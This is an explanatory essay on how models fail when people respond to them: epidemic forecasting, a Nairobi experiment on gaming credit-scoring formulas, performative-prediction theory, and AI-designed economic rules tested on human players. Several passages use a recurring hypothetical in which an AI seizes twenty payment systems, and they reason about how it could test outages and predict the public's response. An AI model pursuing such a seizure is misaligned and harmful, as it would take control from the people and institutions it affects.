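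In simulations reported in *Data-informed parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models*, estimates of people's responses were biased early in a pandemic, when planners most need them. *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling* finds that people's sensitivity to the state of the epidemic varied with the number who had already died, with vaccination, and with signs of fatigue or changing social norms. The α in the formula is therefore not invariant, and a model that includes fear can still fail in a new regime.

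Researchers continue to refine such models. In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) let compliance depend on its burden as well as on the risk of infection, and re-estimate both influences for monthly forecasts. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses a language model for the behavioural part.

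### Steering with a poor forecast

Report 9 also included a policy that needed much less foresight. The government would close schools and impose distancing whenever weekly intensive-care cases passed a threshold, and lift these measures when cases fell far enough. The table shows the results over two years with a threshold of 100 cases a week and isolation of patients and their households in force throughout.

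| People each case infects without precautions | Deaths with no measures | Deaths with the threshold policy | Peak intensive-care beds under the policy | Share of time under distancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 8,300 | 1,300 | 61% |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 10,000 | 1,600 | 66% |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 16,000 | 1,800 | 84% |

Britain could have provided about 5,000 such beds, so the policy worked in the simulation even if the government badly misjudged how fast the virus spread. Such an error mostly meant longer restrictions. This is the strongest support for the reply to Lucas that a planner who can watch one important number and act on it may not need an accurate forecast.

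The policy had to start early, however, because its results took time to appear. If a measure fails and infections double every five days, they will have multiplied by between 7 and 18 in the two to three weeks before hospital figures show the failure. The spare beds made such a delay survivable. In the simulation, people also complied as well with the last round of restrictions as with the first, which is doubtful given the evidence on fatigue.

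The government could also lift a restriction and impose it again. An AI that had seized the payment systems could restore some cards if the queues grew too long, but people would still know that someone had been able to switch them off.

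## Scoring algorithms and the people who learn to game them

Borrowers gain when a lender's model overrates them, whereas people who stayed at home in 2020 weren't trying to make forecasts of deaths wrong. In Kenya, phone apps set loan amounts based on how applicants use their phones, because some habits have correlated with repayment. An applicant who learns which habits count can fake them. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a Bloomberg story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, worked out the formula, took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

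Lenders usually defend themselves by keeping the formula secret and refitting it periodically, which is the standard commercial response to the Lucas critique. Björkegren and colleagues asked whether a lender could do better by predicting how people would respond.

### An experiment in Nairobi

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to put an app on the phones of 1,557 volunteers. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as when people called and texted, but not what they said or wrote. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to the app's predictions about them, for example that they had a high income. They already had the true answers from a survey at enrolment.

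In some weeks, payment did not depend on phone use, which showed how people behaved with nothing at stake. In others, the app paid for a single habit, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers varied the habits and rates at random and used the responses to estimate how much trouble each habit was to fake. They assumed that each extra action is more trouble than the one before, which gives

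extra actions in a week = payment per action ÷ c

where c is the rate at which the trouble rises, in cents. For sending texts, c is about 0.035. The tenth extra text costs 0.35 cents' worth of trouble and the 29th about 1 cent, so someone who earns a cent per text sends about 29 more. For making calls, c is 0.48, and the same cent produces only two more calls.

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings for looking like a particular kind of person, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two formulas. They had fitted the ordinary formula to the weeks when nothing was at stake. For income, it started at $3.01, added 0.6 cents per call made and 0.07 cents per text received, and subtracted 0.4 cents per text sent. They had chosen the gaming-aware formula to minimize error after people responded to it. It subtracted only 0.1 cents per text sent and replaced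 texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

Someone at the 90th percentile of skill found faking twice as easy as someone at the 10th, so once people start faking, their phone habits reflect skill as well as income. If everyone faked equally well, the lender could correct for it by subtracting the same amount from each person's score. Differences in skill can even help a lender if the skilled people are the ones it wants to lend to.

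The researchers also randomly chose who would see the formula and a calculator for trying out different numbers of calls and texts. People who knew only the target were bad at guessing what the app rewarded. Across all the challenges, fewer than four in ten of the measured changes in their habits went in the rewarded direction, compared with three in four among those who saw the formula.

The table shows the typical error in the payments, in dollars, across all the targets. The researchers calculated the forecasts from the earlier weeks.

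| | Ordinary formula | Gaming-aware formula |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast if nobody games | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Forecast if people see the formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary formula raised its error by 23%. Switching to the gaming-aware formula and disclosing it raised the error by only 9%. The gap between the two disclosed formulas is unlikely to be chance across all targets combined, but for income alone it was 5% and could easily be noise.

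The 23% figure is less secure. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeat the comparison for participants whom the app had never paid for the habits in the formula. In that group, the ordinary formula did no worse when disclosed than when secret, although its error when secret was hard to measure precisely. The gaming-aware formula kept its advantage. No formula was very accurate, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income.

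The researchers' structural model overestimated the error of the disclosed ordinary formula by two thirds, but its estimate for the gaming-aware formula was within 3%. They conclude in the appendix that their method works by avoiding formulas that invite faking, and may not need exact measurements of how much faking each formula would cause. A planner facing an unfamiliar public could similarly prefer plans whose success depends little on the responses it understands least. Even if nobody in Nairobi had gamed the formula, using the gaming-aware version would have raised the error by only about 2%.

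Even a rough idea of how hard people find it to change their behavior may be enough to improve a scoring formula. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each incentive. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental estimates. In simulation, a formula based on them still achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement in predicting income, but none in predicting intelligence.

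### Refitting instead of foreseeing

Björkegren and colleagues used the costs they had measured to simulate repeated refitting, rather than refitting a formula on live participants. After about four refits, the ordinary method did nearly as well as the gaming-aware formula, but then it got worse. The decline was small for income, but the formula for intelligence ended up less accurate than if nobody had refitted it.

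They also simulated an invented population in which the most informative habit was the easiest to fake, and half the people found faking ten times as easy as the rest did. The first formula fitted the original data with an average squared error of 0.25, but the error rose to about 4,200 once people responded to the formula. Refitting shifted the weight to other habits, which people then faked, and the error was about 1,500. The next refit returned almost exactly to the original formula, because people had stopped faking the first habit. The cycle was still going after a thousand rounds. A formula that allowed for faking from the start had an error of about 7.

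The lender in this simulation would have had trouble noticing the problem from its tests, because each refitted formula matched the latest data with an error below 2 and failed only after people had responded to it.

Keeping all the old data reduces the swings. In a similar simulation in Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, the lender refitted its formula to the data from all past rounds. The error began near 4,000, fell to 626 after one refit and 8 after two, and then slowly approached the best achievable value of about 2 over a thousand rounds. Nearly all the damage came from the first two formulas, so the reply to Lucas holds if the lender can survive them.

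The same simulation suggests that the lender can skip those two rounds by starting with a structural model of how people respond, even a poor one. The lender's model assumed costs twice as high as the true ones and no links between habits, but its first formula had an error of 11 instead of 4,000. Two refits reduced the error to 2.5. The model helped most at the start, when the lender had no data on people's responses.

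### When refitting settles

Computer scientists call the Nairobi situation *strategic classification*, in which an institution uses a model to sort people and people alter what the model measures to get a better result. It is a special case of performative prediction, which also covers responses that involve no gaming. For instance, drivers who follow a navigation app's advice can clog the road it recommends, and recommendation systems can change what their users like.

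An example with one number shows how refitting can succeed or fail. Suppose a lender publishes θ, the number of calls a week it expects from a typical customer. Customers would average 10 calls if θ were zero, and each unit of θ adds k calls, so they average 10 + kθ. Each month the lender sets θ to the latest average.

If k is 0.5, the published figure goes from 0 to 10, then 15, then 17.5, and approaches 20. At 20, people make exactly as many calls as the lender expects. If k is 1.2, the figure goes to 10, 22 and 36.4 and keeps growing, with each correction larger than the last.

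In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. It centres on a response map, which they call a distribution map and write D(θ). The map gives the whole range of data that appears after someone deploys a model with settings θ. In the example, D(θ) is the range of call counts that people produce when the lender publishes θ. Each case z in those data carries a penalty for error, the loss ℓ(z; θ). The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

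PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *stable* if it is the best fit to the data it brings about, so that refitting leaves it unchanged. It is *optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. The two can differ because refitting compares all models on the data produced by the current one, while performative risk is calculated for each model on the data that model would produce.

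The central theorem of *Performative Prediction* is that repeated refitting converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of people's behaviour to the model. If θ changes by one unit, the data shift by at most ε. The shift is the average distance the cases must move to turn the old data into the new. γ (gamma) is the strong convexity of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as θ moves away from its best value. When γ is large, the data determine θ tightly. β (beta) is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when θ or a data point moves by one unit, so a small β means that new data change the model only slightly.

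If the last refit moved θ by one unit, people's responses shift the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most β × ε. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the next refit moves θ by at most β × ε ÷ γ to bring the slope back to zero. The condition requires this to be less than one, so each move is smaller than the last and the process settles.

If the lender's loss is half the squared error, then γ and β are both 1, and ε is the absolute value of k. The theorem therefore requires k to be between −1 and 1, which agrees with the two sequences above.

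The published figure can still take a long time to settle. With k at 0.5, it comes within 1% of its final value in seven rounds. With k at 0.9, it takes 44 rounds, or more than three and a half years of monthly refits. A planner in a crisis would need k to be well below the limit, and would have to know this before seeing how people respond.

The limit on sensitivity also has to hold for every possible forecast, so a single sudden jump in the response is enough to break it. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability of a fuel shortage. If the figure is at least 50%, the government releases its reserves and no shortage occurs. If it is lower, the government does nothing and the shortage happens. A forecaster who refits to the latest outcome alternates between 0% and 100% and is completely wrong every time. One who ignores the data and always publishes 50% has a squared error of a quarter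 instead of one. This example is adapted from one in *Performative Prediction*, and it has no stable point for refitting to reach. Bank runs and emergency orders plausibly involve jumps of this kind.

Kydland and Prescott simulated the same sort of loop in 1977, with a government that kept refitting its model of investment and changing the tax credit. The theorem gives conditions under which such a loop must settle, but Kydland and Prescott had also raised the question of whether it settles on a good outcome.

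### Settling in the wrong place

*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows how far a stable point can be from the best one. Refitting works well in the paper's simplest case, where the model shifts everyone's behaviour by the same amount. It does worse when the model also makes people differ more from one another, which one would expect to happen where some people fake more easily than others.

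Suppose the lender's k is again 0.5 and the standard deviation of call counts is 1 + 0.5θ. Refitting still leads to 20. The lender is then right about the average, but the standard deviation is 11 calls, so the average squared error is 11², or 121. If the lender published 9 instead, people would average 14.5 calls. The lender would be 5.5 too low on average, but the standard deviation would fall to 5.5. The average squared error would be 5.5² + 5.5², or 60.5, half as much.

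A lender that started at 9 and refitted would move to 14.5, then 17.25, and end up back near 20. Each refit would correct a real mistake, but by the end the lender's error would have doubled. To stay at 9, it would have to keep publishing a figure that doesn't fit the latest data. Kydland and Prescott thought governments found this kind of commitment difficult.

In Kabra and Patel's formula, the error at the stable point exceeds the lowest possible error by a proportion of

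σ² ÷ (1 − k)²

where σ (sigma) is the increase in spread for each unit of θ. The example has σ and k both at 0.5, which gives an excess of 100%. With k at 0.8, the stable point would have more than seven times the lowest possible error. The gap is smaller when people respond weakly. *Performative Prediction* proves that, for suitably well-behaved losses, every stable point lies within a distance of the optimum that shrinks in proportion to ε.

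Regularisation, a penalty on large settings, can fix the problem. In the example, it amounts to dividing each new average by 1.61 before publishing it. The published figure then goes to 6.2, 8.1 and 8.7 and approaches 9. But calculating 1.61 requires knowing k, σ and how people would behave if θ were zero. Kabra and Patel acknowledge that nobody could choose the penalty correctly without a good estimate of such quantities. So refitting can reach the best outcome here, but only by using the response model it was supposed to make unnecessary.

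They also show that refitting never fully settles if each round uses the same limited number of observations. Sampling noise in one round changes what the lender publishes and therefore how people behave, which affects the next round. In the simplest case, this multiplies the typical error by 1 ÷ √(1 − k²), or about 2.3 when k is 0.9. To make refitting settle, the lender can collect ever larger samples or make ever smaller adjustments. Smaller adjustments suit a lender with years of stable business but are a poor fit for a planner whose public may soon change again.

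Even a planner that has found the optimal model would have difficulty recognising it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that a planner can test whether a model is stable by refitting it once on the data it produces. To show that the model is optimal, the planner has to compare it with every other model, each on the data that model would produce. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Moritz Hardt and others that finding a nearly optimal classifier when people game it is computationally intractable in general, although efficient methods exist for some kinds of gaming cost.

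A planner that knows the response map well enough can avoid all these trials. It can deploy thousands of models in a simulation, watch how people respond, and release only the best one. For this reason, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* classifies problems by how much the planner knows about the map. If the planner has to estimate the map from samples, errors in the estimate carry over into its choice of model. The Nairobi researchers estimated their map by making small, randomised payments over many weeks to people who had agreed to take part. An AI considering seizing twenty payment systems could randomise small outages, but it could not test a seizure itself on a small, harmless scale.

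### Which side adapts faster

In the basic theory, people respond fully to each model before the next refit, and they respond as if it were the first model anyone had deployed. Lucas's firms did neither, because they invested according to how often they expected the tax credit to come and go, and those expectations depended on experience. Borrowers who have watched a lender change its formula every month may learn to predict the next change, and the policy rule they adapt to is then the practice of refitting itself. Researchers have begun to study versions of the theory in which the response to a model also depends on what came before it.

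In the lender's example, a slow response can make an unstable loop stable. Suppose k is −1.2, so people move against the published figure, as the public did when high forecasts of deaths made them more careful. If they respond at once, the figure goes from 10 to −2 to 12.4 to −4.9, and the swings keep growing. (A negative number of calls is impossible, but θ could equally be a change from normal.) If people instead close only half the gap between their current behaviour and their full response each month, the figure goes from 10 to 4, then 4.6, and settles near 4.5.

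With k at 1.2, delay helps less. If people close a tenth of the gap each month, the figure rises from 10 to 11.2, 12.4 and 13.7. The lender's forecasts for these months are each off by just over one call, whereas its second forecast was off by 12 when people responded at once. But the figure still rises without limit, and the errors grow by 2% a month. A planner that refits much faster than people adapt can therefore have an excellent record of short-term forecasts while moving steadily towards an outcome it would never have chosen. Lucas made a similar point about the adaptive forecasters of his day.

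Speed also affects who has to anticipate whom. The usual theory of strategic classification assumes that the institution leads. It commits to a formula and people respond, and its best choice is the optimal point because it has allowed for their response in advance. Tijana Zrnic, who co-wrote *Performative Prediction*, and other colleagues argued in 2021 that the order depends on which side updates more often. If a lender refits its formula every night and its customers change their habits once a year, the customers in effect lead, because the formula soon adjusts to each new habit. They found that this reversal can leave both sides better off.

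An AI that re-estimated its model every minute would usually adapt faster than the people it was modeling. That would help it track a crowd outside a bank, but it would help less with deciding what to announce to the crowd, because the AI would have to predict a response that has not happened yet. Secrecy might delay people who want to game the model, since the Nairobi participants who had not seen the formula mostly failed to game it. But they had less than a week for each challenge and at most about $10 to gain. The man with the 30 SIM cards spent months on the problem, and people trying to recover control of their countries' money would have far more reason to persist.

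The AI would probably not be the only forecaster refitting. Kabra and Patel describe performativity with several agents as largely unexplored. Suppose the example had two lenders, each publishing a figure, and people added 0.6 calls for every call in either one. If only one lender published, its figure would settle at 25. If both refit every month, each figure goes to 10, 22, 36.4 and keeps growing without limit, as it did for one lender with k at 1.2. Each lender could have correctly measured people's response to its own figure and concluded that refitting was safe. After a seizure of the payment systems, central banks, commercial banks and shops would all be revising their forecasts of the same crowds, and the AI's measurements from quieter weeks would not include the effect of those revisions.

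## Economic rules designed by AI and tried on people

A lender that refits its formula has to use it on borrowers to learn how they respond. Since 2020, two groups of AI researchers have tried to do most of this learning in advance. They built simulated people, used a program to search for the economic rule that worked best on them, and then tested that rule on real people who had never encountered it.

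### Taxes for simulated workers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the software company Salesforce, describes a small simulated economy in which four workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more per house. A tax-setter chooses rates for seven income brackets in each of ten tax years, and every worker gets an equal share of the revenue.

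The workers and the tax-setter are neural networks that learn by trial and error. Each worker is trained to maximise its own well-being, which rises with coins and falls with labour. The tax-setter is trained to maximise equality multiplied by total income.

A second version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), states that the framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the workers adapt along with the policy. In Lucas's notation, the simulation is supposed to supply the whole function θ(λ), not just its value under one policy. Training therefore starts with highly random taxes, so that workers learn to respond to a wide range of rates before the tax-setter starts looking for good ones.

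This answers Lucas's critique for the simulated workers. For real people, it works only if Zheng and colleagues were right to hold fixed what workers want, what they can do, and how well they pursue their goals. The researchers did not estimate these from anyone's behaviour. They considered only rational behaviour and warned against applying their conclusions to any real economy.

The main rival to the AI's taxes was a formula published by the economist Emmanuel Saez in 2001:

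tax rate = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + α × e)

G is the weight the government gives to people above a certain income, and α reflects how incomes are distributed. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's income rises when they keep 1% more of each extra coin. If G is 0.4 and α is 2, the tax rate is 55% when e is 0.25 and 38% when e is 0.5. In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues estimated e from the 30,000 most recent incomes and tax rates in the simulation, so the formula benefited from a constantly updated estimate.

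The AI's taxes still scored 16% higher than the formula's on equality times income, or 12% higher in the 2021 version. In a simpler economy where each person makes a single decision, the case the formula is designed for, the AI arrived at nearly the same taxes as the formula.

The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 200 coins earned in a year and 20% above that. A worker who earns 200 coins in each of two years pays 200 in tax, but one who earns 400 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 140. The most skilled workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes in this way without being programmed to.

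### The same taxes with human players

Zheng and colleagues then recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to play the workers. Groups of four played five-minute games under no taxes, US federal rates, the Saez rates and an AI-designed schedule, in random order. Participants earned about $11 for a session of four games.

In one batch of 51 games, the AI's tax schedule did significantly better than no taxes on equality multiplied by income, but about as well as the Saez and federal rates. In another batch of 60, it beat all three alternatives on a different measure, well-being weighted towards the players with the fewest coins.

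The trial therefore did not reproduce the 16% gain, but it wasn't a clean test of it. In the simulation, the tax-setter could change its rates every year, while the human players faced one fixed schedule, which the researchers chose because it was competitive with the Saez rates in simulation. They also removed trading because they could not design a usable interface for it, and divided the income thresholds by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

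Unlike the simulated workers, people also blocked one another's way to the wood and stone, and sometimes trapped each other in corners. The simulated workers could profit from trading with a neighbour, and building houses as barriers would have wasted their time. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trading partly explains the blocking. If so, workers retrained in a world without trade might have learned to block too, and the fault would lie in the simulated world rather than in the assumption of rationality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists reliance on accurate simulators among the limits on what such methods have achieved.

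The researchers left out 14 of the 125 games because total income was below 1,000 coins. They had noticed lost connections and idle players in some games, but this cut-off could also remove games in which people spent their time fighting over resources.

Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) raise a different problem in *Deep mechanism design*, a review co-written by one of the AI Economist's designers. The AI set tax rates for simulated workers who had no vote. The rates exceeded 50% at every income and reached 80% for people on lower incomes, and Tacchetti and colleagues doubt they would be politically acceptable.

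### A rule that has to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, made winning votes the AI's objective. In their investment game, four players each receive coins every round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. One player gets 10 coins a round, and the other three all get the same number, between 2 and 10.

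Suppose the poorer players get 4 coins each and everyone contributes everything. The fund grows from 22 coins to 35.2. If the rule returns money in proportion to coins contributed, the rich player gets 16 and the others get 6.4 each. If it returns money in proportion to the *share* of their own coins that players contributed, everyone gets 8.8. The rich player would then do better by contributing nothing and keeping all 10 coins, which would leave the others with 6.4 each. So a rule that favors the majority can leave them with less to divide.

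The researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, collected pilot games from about 4,000 people and trained neural networks to imitate the players by predicting how many coins a player would contribute next, given the game so far. A simple formula determined each imitation's vote, and it favoured the rule under which the imitation earned more relative to its starting coins. A designer network then adjusted its own rule to win as many of these votes as possible. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, added the new games to the data, and repeated the process.

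The final rule paid people according to the share of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. New players tried this rule and one of three standard rules for ten rounds each, then voted on which of the two to play again for money. The AI's rule won 66% of 776 votes against equal division and 61% of 740 against division by coins contributed. It won 54% of votes against division by share contributed (951 of the 1,768 listed in the supplement).

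The table compares the AI rule's share of the real votes with its share of the imitations' votes.

| Coins for each poorer player | Against equal division: real | Imitated | Against division by coins: real | Imitated | Against division by share: real | Imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 61% | 62% | 61% | 44% | 51% |
| 4 | 70% | 62% | 67% | 55% | 52% | 51% |
| 6 | 63% | 64% | 58% | 53% | 58% | 52% |
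| 8 | 69% | 64% | 58% | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| 10 | 71% | 68% | 60% | 52% | 65% | 52% |

The imitations predicted the winner in 14 of the 15 contests and missed the vote share by about five percentage points on average. Some of that error is noise, because most contests had only about 150 votes. But against division by share, the imitations predicted a narrow win at every level of inequality. The real results ranged from a clear victory to a clear defeat where inequality was greatest, which a planner relying on the imitations would not have foreseen.

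Koster and colleagues also tested whether they needed human data. They trained a second designer on simulated players who pursued their own earnings, much like the workers in the AI Economist. Among 736 new people, 57% preferred the rule designed using imitations of human players. The second designer's rule favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the rich player soon stopped contributing, which hurt everyone. The simulated players had adjusted gradually, at speeds chosen so that they would settle near the end of the ten rounds, and real players may have given up sooner. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the two rules were about equally popular.

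But human data are not always necessary. *The Good Shepherd* (2022) used simulated learners to train a rule for a similar game, then tried it on 236 groups of people. The results were consistent with the simulation.

### Collecting new data for each new rule

Models that imitate people learn from the behavior of people who played under older rules. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox, because a designer needs good models of people to find a successful rule, but needs people to play under that rule to build those models.

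Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) dealt with this in *HCMD-zero* by moving in steps. They started with a random rule, recorded people playing under it, trained models to imitate them, improved the rule, and tried the new version on new people. They did this seven times, with 42 to 101 groups in each round and 1,656 people in total. They stopped each intermediate redesign after 2,000 small adjustments to limit how far the models had to extrapolate, and allowed 10,000 only at the end. The final rule was more popular than a strong existing one. The whole study cost about $40,000.

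This is re-estimation under nearly ideal conditions. A bad rule cost its players a few coins, and nobody was subject to it while the researchers retrained the imitations. Each round also began with new players who, unlike the borrowers and firms in earlier cases, had no memory of previous rules and no reason to guess what the next one would be.

### Sharing a field of flowers

A later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), used a game in which a bad rule could do lasting damage. A manager hands out flowers from a field of at most 200 to four players, who keep some and replant the rest. The replanted amount grows by 40%. The field lasts indefinitely if players keep no more than 29% of what they receive, but it never recovers if it reaches zero.

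Equal division usually led to a rapid collapse because people left the replanting to others. Division in proportion to replanting shut out anyone who replanted nothing in even one round, because that player then received nothing to replant. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but none of them still had all four players taking part at the end.

The researchers again trained a designer on imitations of human players. Its rule cut off players who failed to replant, but usually only for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It also shared more equally when the field was full. In the first experiment, with 160 groups, players under this rule earned about 150% more than under proportional division, the best of the standard rules, and their earnings were more equal. The imitations had predicted the results closely for every rule.

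The researchers then wrote a simpler rule with the same main feature. It mixes equal and proportional division, and gives equal division a weight of

w = (flowers in the field ÷ 200)^22

With 180 flowers, w is about 0.1, so the rule is almost entirely proportional. With 194, w is about 0.5, and with a full field it is 1. No human had played under this rule, but the imitations predicted that it would do about as well as the AI's rule, and it did in the next experiment.

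That is the best evidence in these studies that learned imitations can predict behaviour under a new rule, although the rule, like the BART railway, mostly recombined familiar parts. According to the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the 537 training games included many with w fixed at a random value, as well as some under an early AI rule. The imitations were therefore trained on people's responses to offers across the whole range from equal to proportional, but not on responses to w changing during a game.

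For a third experiment, the researchers trained new imitations on 990 games, including games under the earlier AI rule, and used them to design another rule. Players earned more under this new rule than under the simple one, whereas the earlier AI rule had only matched the simple one. Retraining may have helped, but this experiment also had twice as many groups per rule, so it could detect a smaller difference.

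Players still preferred the simple rule and rated it fairer and easier to understand. The instructions explained how the simple rule worked but described only the aim of the AI's rule, so the preference may partly reflect this difference in explanation.

People might also have learned to exploit the AI's rule over time. In a fourth experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row under either the newest AI rule or proportional division. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI's rule and fell under proportional division. This is encouraging for a designer, although the three games lasted only about 80 rounds in total. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks, simulating players who each manage a local pool and exchange resources with their neighbours.

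### What the players could not do

Players in all these games could contribute, withhold or, in the tax game, get in one another's way. They could not reject the rule, organise against the designer or look for another game. The researchers discarded every flower game in which someone dropped out, about 10% of the total. Discarding a game makes sense when a player loses their internet connection, but it means the imitations never learned what makes people walk away.

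The participants had volunteered and had little reason to mislead the designer. In the Democratic AI experiments, the most anyone could earn was £8. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people may change their behaviour to influence a rule if they know it will be trained on that behaviour, and that these methods are not guaranteed to be robust to such people. They add that models that imitate people do not account for equilibrium effects, such as the jump in demand for telephones once enough other people own one.

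Players' beliefs about who made the rule could also matter. The screens in these games called the AI a "referee" or a "manager". *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,395 people bid against a human or an AI. The description of the opponent varied independently of whether it was a human or an AI, and the description affected how people competed. Imitations trained on games with a "manager" may therefore poorly predict how people behave when they know an AI is in charge.

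An AI planning to seize twenty payment systems could train imitations of the public on years of ordinary payments and small outages, and the flower game suggests these imitations might predict the response to a somewhat larger outage well. To predict responses to still larger outages using the method in *HCMD-zero*, the AI would have to cause a series of increasingly severe outages and retrain the imitations after each one. Unlike the new players in each round of that study, the public would remember the earlier outages, and the banks would be looking for their cause.

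## Language models as stand-ins for people

DeepMind's imitation players learned only from people who had played the same games, so the researchers had to pay new participants to try each new rule. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has far more to learn from because it is trained on a vast collection of human writing. A researcher can describe a person and a situation to it and ask what the person would do, even if nobody has ever been in that situation.

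Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, call a person simulated by a language model *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational person of economic theory. They argue that *Homo silicus* is less exposed to the Lucas critique than the simulated people in older models because it can reason about a changed situation instead of following a fixed rule. They devote only one paragraph to this argument and don't test it directly, and they have a financial interest in software for such simulations. *LLM Economist* (2025) makes a similar claim for a simulation in which language-model citizens periodically vote on who sets their taxes.

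### How a described person could adapt

A response model fitted to the baker's receipts has no input for the fact that her discount is now daily. With a language model, she can add that fact to the description of the customer. If the model has learned from text how people behave when they know a price is about to fall, it may predict that a noon customer would wait until five. In Lucas's notation, she changes λ in the description and the model supplies the new θ.

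Horton and his co-authors think a language model can learn this in two ways. Its training text includes much of published social science, so it may apply a known finding or theory. It also includes reviews, negotiations, advice and arguments, in which people explain what they want and how they decide.

One of their simulations tests the effect of a rule change. A simulated employer must hire one of two dishwashers. The applicant without experience asks for $13 an hour, and the one with a year's experience asks for between $12 and $17. A minimum wage of $15 then raises any lower request to $15. Across 43 language models, the minimum wage shifted hiring towards experienced workers, as Horton had found in a field experiment in an online labour market. This is an easy test, because standard economic theory already predicts that an employer will choose the experienced worker when both cost the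 same.

The size of the shift depended on whether the description gave a typical wage for the job. The minimum wage raised the average experience of the person hired by about one month without that figure, and by about three months when the description gave a typical wage of $12. Horton and colleagues suggest that a model without the figure infers one from the applicants' wage requests, as a human manager might. Lucas's tax credit posed the same problem, because an economist had to specify what the firm expected before solving its decision again. A language model will produce an answer even if nobody specifies these expectations, so a planner may not notice which ones the answer depends on.

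### Experiments that were not yet public

It is hard to tell whether a language model has predicted an experiment's result or repeated the published one. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* proposes that the training data contain nothing from the experiment being simulated, but acknowledges that this is difficult to enforce when someone else trained the model on a massive collection of text.

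In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate how such a sample would respond to each version of the survey. The predicted effect was the difference in the average simulated answer between versions. Predicted effects correlated with actual effects at 0.85.

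The later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects stayed high for studies that were not public when its training data ended, which is good evidence that it wasn't recalling the results. The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies (large studies that test many interventions at once), but GPT-4's accuracy was still comparable to that of experts' pooled forecasts.

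GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects, an error that correlation does not measure. Suppose three messages would shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9. The correlation is perfect, and a campaigner could safely use the model to choose the best message. But if the campaigner needed a shift of 5 points, the model would wrongly predict that two of the messages would achieve it.

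The unpublished experiments also differed only modestly from the training data. They presented new material, but in a familiar kind of survey. Participants had no money at stake and didn't have to guess what other people would do.

### Altered tasks and unfamiliar games

Centaur's accuracy on new participants is little evidence of its accuracy under new conditions, but the model has also been given harder tests. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained it on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, according to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026).

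Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on three tasks that differed from those it was trained on. The first was a familiar task with a new story, in which magic carpets replaced spaceships. The second offered three options where the closest training task had two. The third was a set of logic problems, a kind of task absent from Psych-101. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama in all three. Llama's training text may include papers about these experiments, though probably not the participants' individual choices, so leakage is a limited worry here.

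These changes are larger than a change of participants, but they don't alter people's motives or their relation to the experimenter. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* raises theoretical concerns about treating Centaur's accuracy as a sign that it resembles human cognition. This matters to a planner because a model that reaches the right answers by a different route from people may diverge from them as soon as conditions change.

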